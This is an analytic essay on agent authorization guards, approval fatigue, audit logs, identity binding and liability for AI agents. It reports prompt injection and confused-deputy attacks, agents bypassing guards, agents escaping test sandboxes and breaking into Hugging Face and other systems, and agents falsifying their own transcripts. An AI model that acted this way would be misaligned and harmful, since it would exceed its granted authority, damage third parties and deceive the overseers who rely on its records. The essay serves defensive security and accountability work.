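Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tried to measure how much an outside guard helps. They assume that an attacker completely controls the model's output and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it was given. Their four threats are:

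- a "confused deputy", meaning an agent that an attacker tricks into misusing legitimate authority
- a stolen token
- an agent that acquires permissions beyond its task
- a compromised sub-agent

Dantuluri and Sundi first examined four widely used systems for building or connecting agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a live model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP authorization specification. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of their eight security requirements, which include narrowing permissions at each handoff and making access decisions outside the model. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, and developers can add their own controls. MCP did better. It uses short-lived tokens that each work at one server, but its specification does not require permissions to narrow from one agent to the next.

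Dantuluri and Sundi then built a guard in about 160 lines of Python. It issues a narrower token at each handoff, ties it to the receiving agent and checks every tool call. The guard blocked all four threats, withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with an inherited broad token, but an average of only 1.5 with the guard. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, too little delay to justify leaving the decision to the model.

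The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 is less informative than it looks, because the guard permits only the delegated actions and the second number therefore mostly reflects how small the simulated tasks were. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for a company that sells this type of product, and they leave tests with a live model for later. Their success against the confused deputy is limited too, because the guard checks tokens, not purposes, and can stop a misuse only if it falls outside the narrowed permission. A GitHub agent that legitimately needed both repositories would pass the check even when misusing its access to them.

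Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered their tools without authentication.

### When a correct refusal hurts the user

A guard can also enforce its rules correctly and still leave the user worse off. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue this in a position paper, *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, using a worked example rather than an experiment. A user tells an agent to secure a rental apartment. The agent may pay a holding deposit, which the user forfeits if the application fails, and may send only the required documents. After it pays the deposit, the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. The guard detects the violation and stops the whole task, so the user loses the deposit and gets only an error message.

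A person dealing with the same agency could also have lost the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman reply that a person could have negotiated, or decided that the apartment was worth the loss of privacy, whereas the guard made the choice without asking. The agent might have avoided the problem by requesting the list of documents before it paid. Even so, Lampson's policies also require that authorized people get what they need, and a guard that can only allow or deny does nothing to help them once a task is half finished.

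Bhatia and Neuman want each permission to carry instructions for undoing its effects, such as canceling a pending charge. Where an action can't be undone, the system should explain the trade-off and let the user decide. They also want systems to report separately whether a payment is within budget, which anyone can confirm afterwards, and whether it is what the user wanted, which has no definite answer. For the latter, they would report an estimate and require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. They admit that nobody knows how to calibrate such an estimate, since users' later feedback shows what they will tolerate more than what they originally meant.

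Asking the user has its own weakness because people stop reading the questions. South describes an agent that manages an advertising budget and turns one instruction into hundreds of operations within seconds. No one can review hundreds of requests, so the user either approves them all by reflex or gives up on the agent. The discoverers of the GitHub attack said that careful approval of each action would have prevented it, but according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, they suspected that many users choose "always allow".

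Lampson would have expected this, because he held that people won't put up with much inconvenience for security, and an approval prompt is an inconvenience that nearly always proves unnecessary. South and colleagues would use fixed rules for routine requests and save prompts for rare or sensitive ones. Zhou and Zhang would let one approval cover all the operations that carry out the same decision. Both approaches should reduce prompts, but the system then has to recognize which requests are sensitive, and attackers will try to make harmful ones look routine.

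### Actions the guard never sees

All of these controls depend on the agent's requests passing through a guard. Agents that operate a web browser often bypass the guards built for software. South notes that they click and type in the user's own session, so a website can hardly tell them from the user, and the permissions attached to the site's programming interface never apply. A guard can also miss a change in what a tool does. If an approved tool starts forwarding data to another company but its name and inputs stay the same, the guard will keep approving it.

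Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A list of permitted tools offers little protection against an agent that finds a way around it.

The usual remedy is to place the guard lower, where it is harder to bypass. Zhou and Zhang describe one system that intercepts a browser's network requests and another that confines the programs behind an agent's tools. The lower the guard, the less information it has about what a request means. For example, a purchase and a search may both appear as messages to the same website. Confinement also leaves openings, because the agent has to reach something outside the sandbox to be useful. Lampson warned that any program accessible from inside the sandbox must be paranoid about what it is asked to do, and that "it's hard to get this right".

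## Auditing: records, responsibility and punishment

Lampson calls auditing extremely important in his 2004 paper but gives it only two paragraphs. To decide on a request, the guard has to collect the whole chain of evidence and the rules that connect it. If the guard also records them, the log entry amounts to a proof of the decision. An auditor can later recheck each link and find out whether the guard allowed something it shouldn't have, and why.

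When the agent bought Alice a $420 flight, an ordinary log might have recorded only that her account bought a ticket. Lampson's log would also contain her signed delegation for flights under $500, the agent's signed request and the rule that linked the two. If Alice disputes the charge, an auditor can check this evidence without having to trust the airline.

The log entry proves only that the decision followed from the evidence, not that Alice wanted this flight or that the airline issued the ticket. The entry may also omit part of the proof. Lampson describes systems that replace several links in the proof with a single one. An operating system does this when it checks a user's rights once, on opening a file, and then remembers the answer. If a service logs only the shortened version, the auditor can't see how the agent got its permission.

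### What the record must contain

An auditor needs to know which agent acted, for whom, under which permission, exactly what it asked for and what happened. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is drafting a framework for agent identity that includes a minimum audit record. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) was adopted by an IETF working group and is now called AIMS. The July version (IETF, 2026) compares with these needs as follows.

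| What the auditor needs | What the minimum record holds |
|---|---|
| The agent | An authenticated agent identifier |
| The person it acted for | The user or system behind the request, when there is one |
| The permission used | The guard's decision, but not the permission itself |
| The action and its details | The action and the tool or resource, but not details such as a price or recipient |
| The result | Nothing |

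The remaining fields are a time and a reference number for matching entries across logs, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access.

A record of Alice's purchase could meet this minimum without including the price, and then nobody could check the purchase against her $500 limit. The draft tells organizations to keep enough information to reconstruct what an agent did, and they can log more than the minimum. But Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds that the September version of AIMS still leaves out the details that determine an action's effect. A separate proposal posted with the IETF would add a signed record tied to the exact request the guard approved, and a second tied to the request that was sent.

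The log should also record how permissions are handed over. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, gives the example of Bob asking Alice to let Carol read a file. The log shows that Alice gave Carol access, but not that Bob asked for it. If Carol misuses the file and Alice doesn't know her, Alice has nobody to hold responsible.

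### Who keeps the log

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that software can record its own work much more thoroughly than an employee can. An early proposal for using this ability, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), recommended studying activity logs alongside agent identifiers and real-time monitoring.

Two parties are expected to keep logs. The deployer, the company that runs the agent and offers it to users, can see everything that goes in and out of the agent. A tool provider, such as an airline's booking site, sees only the requests it receives. The deployer's log is more useful for explaining the agent's behavior, and the provider's for showing the effects of that behavior. Depending on the risk, the logs would range from brief summaries to a full record of the agent's actions.

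Some logs would have to outlast the agent. In one example, a company tells an agent to keep finding the job candidates who will contribute most over the long term. Any bias in its choices might become visible only after years and across many companies. By then a newer agent might have taken over, and an investigator might need to combine both agents' logs.

This arrangement fails when someone runs a downloadable model on their own hardware, because there is no deployer to keep a log. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for very large deployments. But if someone ran a single agent on a home computer, only the services it contacted would record its activity.

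### Five properties of an auditable agent

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define what an auditor needs in order to reach a defensible verdict. They imagine a company's agent that reads customer records and emails someone outside the company, who reports the next day that the message disclosed private information. The record of this event needs five properties:

- Action recoverability means that each relevant action appears in enough detail to reconstruct it.
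- Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes retries, blocked attempts and approvals. If a policy check stopped a first version of the email, the auditor should see that version too.
- Policy checkability means that an auditor can decide mechanically from the record whether the agent followed a given rule.
- Responsibility attribution means that the auditor can follow the action back through tools and other agents to the person who started it.
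- Evidence integrity means that nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

The third property allows for three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record can't settle the question. Nian and colleagues show that the record can never settle the question if the rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains. For example, an auditor can't check Alice's limit using a log without prices, even if it has a million entries.

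They support their case with three studies. In the first, a scanning tool found 617 security weaknesses in six prominent open-source agent projects and rated 44% of them critical. Nearly two-thirds involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. This is only indirect evidence about auditing, because the scan looked for security flaws, not gaps in logs.

The second study tested Aegis, a guard that intercepts each tool call, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a poor reason not to keep a log. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, but the researchers had selected the attacks, so the result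 is weak evidence of how well it would block new ones. Its records identify the agent that made the call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

The third study examined what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. Its method plants statistical patterns in each agent's choice of words, which let an auditor with the right key tell which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82% to 87% of the text. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, a separate measure of attribution to individual agents reached only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for competing methods. Attribution that weak might give an investigator a lead, but it doesn't justify blaming anyone. The method also requires someone to plant the patterns in advance, and it can't trace payments or deleted files because it works only on text.

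### Why a signed log can be incomplete

Nian and colleagues define a digitally signed log as the strongest grade of integrity. Zhao uses a hypothetical firm that says "a person approves every external email" to show why even a signed log isn't enough.

Zhao makes the firm's claim checkable by narrowing it to emails with attachments sent in March. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the file in advance. The agent logs what it sent, an authorization server logs the approvals, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. For one email, all three logs match. For another, the agent logged that the user clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the server has no record of an approval. If the server's log is complete, this one exception disproves the firm's claim.

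The agent's log is signed, and each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so later changes can be detected. The log passes every check and lists three emails, but the email gateway delivered four.

A signature confirms who wrote an entry, and it can't reveal an entry that nobody wrote. Zhao proves the point by comparing two possible histories. Suppose emails a and b had approval and email c did not:

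History 1: the agent sent a and b, and logged a and b.

History 2: the agent sent a, b and c, and logged a and b.

An auditor who reads only the agent's log has to give the same verdict in both cases. Because the claim is true in the first and false in the second, the auditor can safely conclude only that the log is not enough to decide whether it is true. The gateway's record distinguishes the two cases, because it includes c only in the second. In an experiment that Zhao cites, researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. Hash-chaining that log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

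Zhao therefore recommends keeping a second record, not written by the agent, for every type of consequential action and regularly comparing the two. For Alice's flight, the airline's sales records would do. Other actions, such as editing a file on the user's own computer, may not naturally produce a second record. If a gateway keeps the second record, an agent that gets around the gateway avoids both the check and the log. The second record may also reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. In Zhao's example, a person using the same account could have sent the fourth email.

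Agents have already tampered with their own records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the OpenAI agent transcripts they evaluated for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation organization METR.

### The privacy cost

The more an agent does for someone, the more its log reveals about that person. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such logs for surveillance, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through a few companies. Keeping a second log adds another place where the information can leak. Some businesses already pay for language models from providers that promise not to keep the customer's inputs and outputs.

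Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how much detail each party can see and how many records it can open. An investigator might have to show a compelling need before learning a user's name. Deleting fields is riskier, because each deletion may make some rule impossible to check. Hashes partly solve this problem. Zhao's mail gateway logs a hash of each attachment, so an auditor can confirm that a particular file was sent even though the log doesn't contain the file.

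### From records to deterrence

Lampson values logs because they make punishment possible. Suppose a man could make $20,000 by using an agent to sell nonexistent concert tickets, and a conviction would be as bad for him as losing $200,000. He should stay honest, by Lampson's rule, if the chance of punishment is above 10%.

That chance is the product of several others. Victims have to report the fraud, the records have to show which agent committed it, someone has to connect the agent to him, and a court has to convict. Identity binding raises the third. With invented figures:

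| Situation | Reported | Agent identified | Traced to him | Convicted | Overall chance | Expected punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identity binding | 50% | 80% | 5% | 75% | 1.5% | $3,000 |
| Identity binding | 50% | 80% | 50% | 75% | 15% | $30,000 |
| Identity binding, poor logs | 50% | 40% | 50% | 75% | 7.5% | $15,000 |

Identity binding makes the fraud unprofitable on average, but poor logs or a hired stand-in make it profitable again. If the offender pays someone $1,000 to register the agent, and this lowers the chance of tracing it to him back to 5%, his expected cost is $4,000 including the fee. An offender in a country that won't prosecute him can ignore this calculation. Like Lampson's door lock, identity binding deters casual offenders more than organized ones.

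### Whom punishment can reach

The calculation also assumes that the offender minds being punished. Bucci and colleagues write that AI agents are "almost impervious to the consequences of bad acts", and ask whether an agent would care if someone fired it. If an agent doesn't mind punishment, the threat of it won't deter the agent, however good the logs are. Shutting an agent down stops it, but a malicious user can start another just like it. Developers can try to train the next version to behave better, but Bucci and colleagues say this has had only modest success.

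Punishment therefore has to fall on people and companies. Bucci and colleagues name the person who gave the agent its task and the providers of the agent, the model and the tools. A chain of delegations can help show who answers to whom. If Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, and Dave misuses the permission, Alice can hold Bob responsible without knowing who Dave is. Bob can then hold Carol responsible, and Carol can hold Dave responsible. If Dave is an AI agent, whoever set it to work has to be held responsible instead.

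A user who tells an agent to commit fraud is the obvious person to punish. Responsibility is harder to assign after a prompt injection, because the attacker may be impossible to find and the user gained nothing. The user may have granted too much access, but the deployer chose the default settings and the developer built a model that follows planted instructions. Liability will deter most if it falls on whoever could have prevented the harm most easily, which will often be the deployer or the developer.

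A pending lawsuit tests whether a state can hold a developer liable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He calls the company a public nuisance for knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and wants the court to order changes and make it give up any profits from these practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also accuses it of unfair business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*) and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified,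 and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

Lampson's "speaks for" relation is of little help here, because it makes a principal responsible only for statements within the authority it delegated, and nobody had authorized the agents to attack Hugging Face. Bonta instead targets OpenAI's own conduct: its safeguards and its public promises. The case is also simpler than most future ones will be, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents, leaving no customer to share the blame. A ruling against OpenAI would not settle who pays when a customer misconfigures an agent.

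The suit also raises Zhao's problem of the missing second record. Smalley reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Hugging Face can examine its own servers, but OpenAI, the company under investigation, may hold the only log of an incident that stayed inside the company.

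### Recovery and refusal

Lampson's other defenses matter more where punishment isn't possible. One is recovery, which he says helps a lot when someone has damaged data or disrupted a service, but doesn't help with secrecy. For AI agents, recovery could include rollbacks, which undo an action the way a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. After the GitHub attack, in which an agent hijacked by prompt injection published private data, the owner could have deleted the post but not any copies other people had made. Easy rollbacks can also make users careless, because someone else bears the consequences of their mistakes. Charging a fee for each reversal would give users some reason to supervise their agents.

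Recovery also depends on someone noticing the damage. A developer may never learn what its agent did to a stranger's website, and no company monitors an agent that runs on a private computer. Incident reports from the people and agents affected could reveal the damage in both cases, if somebody filters out false reports. Companies will report their own failures more readily if the reports are confidential, but confidentiality makes the companies harder to punish.

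In a 2005 talk, *Accountability and Freedom*, Lampson suggested accepting traffic only from parties that someone can hold to account, to avoid chasing offenders whom nobody can identify. A bank could apply this by refusing any agent without a verified owner, so that it deals only with agents whose owners have something to lose, although a stand-in for the real owner could still get through. This would also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. A bank can probably justify excluding them, but a news site or a public library would have a much weaker case.
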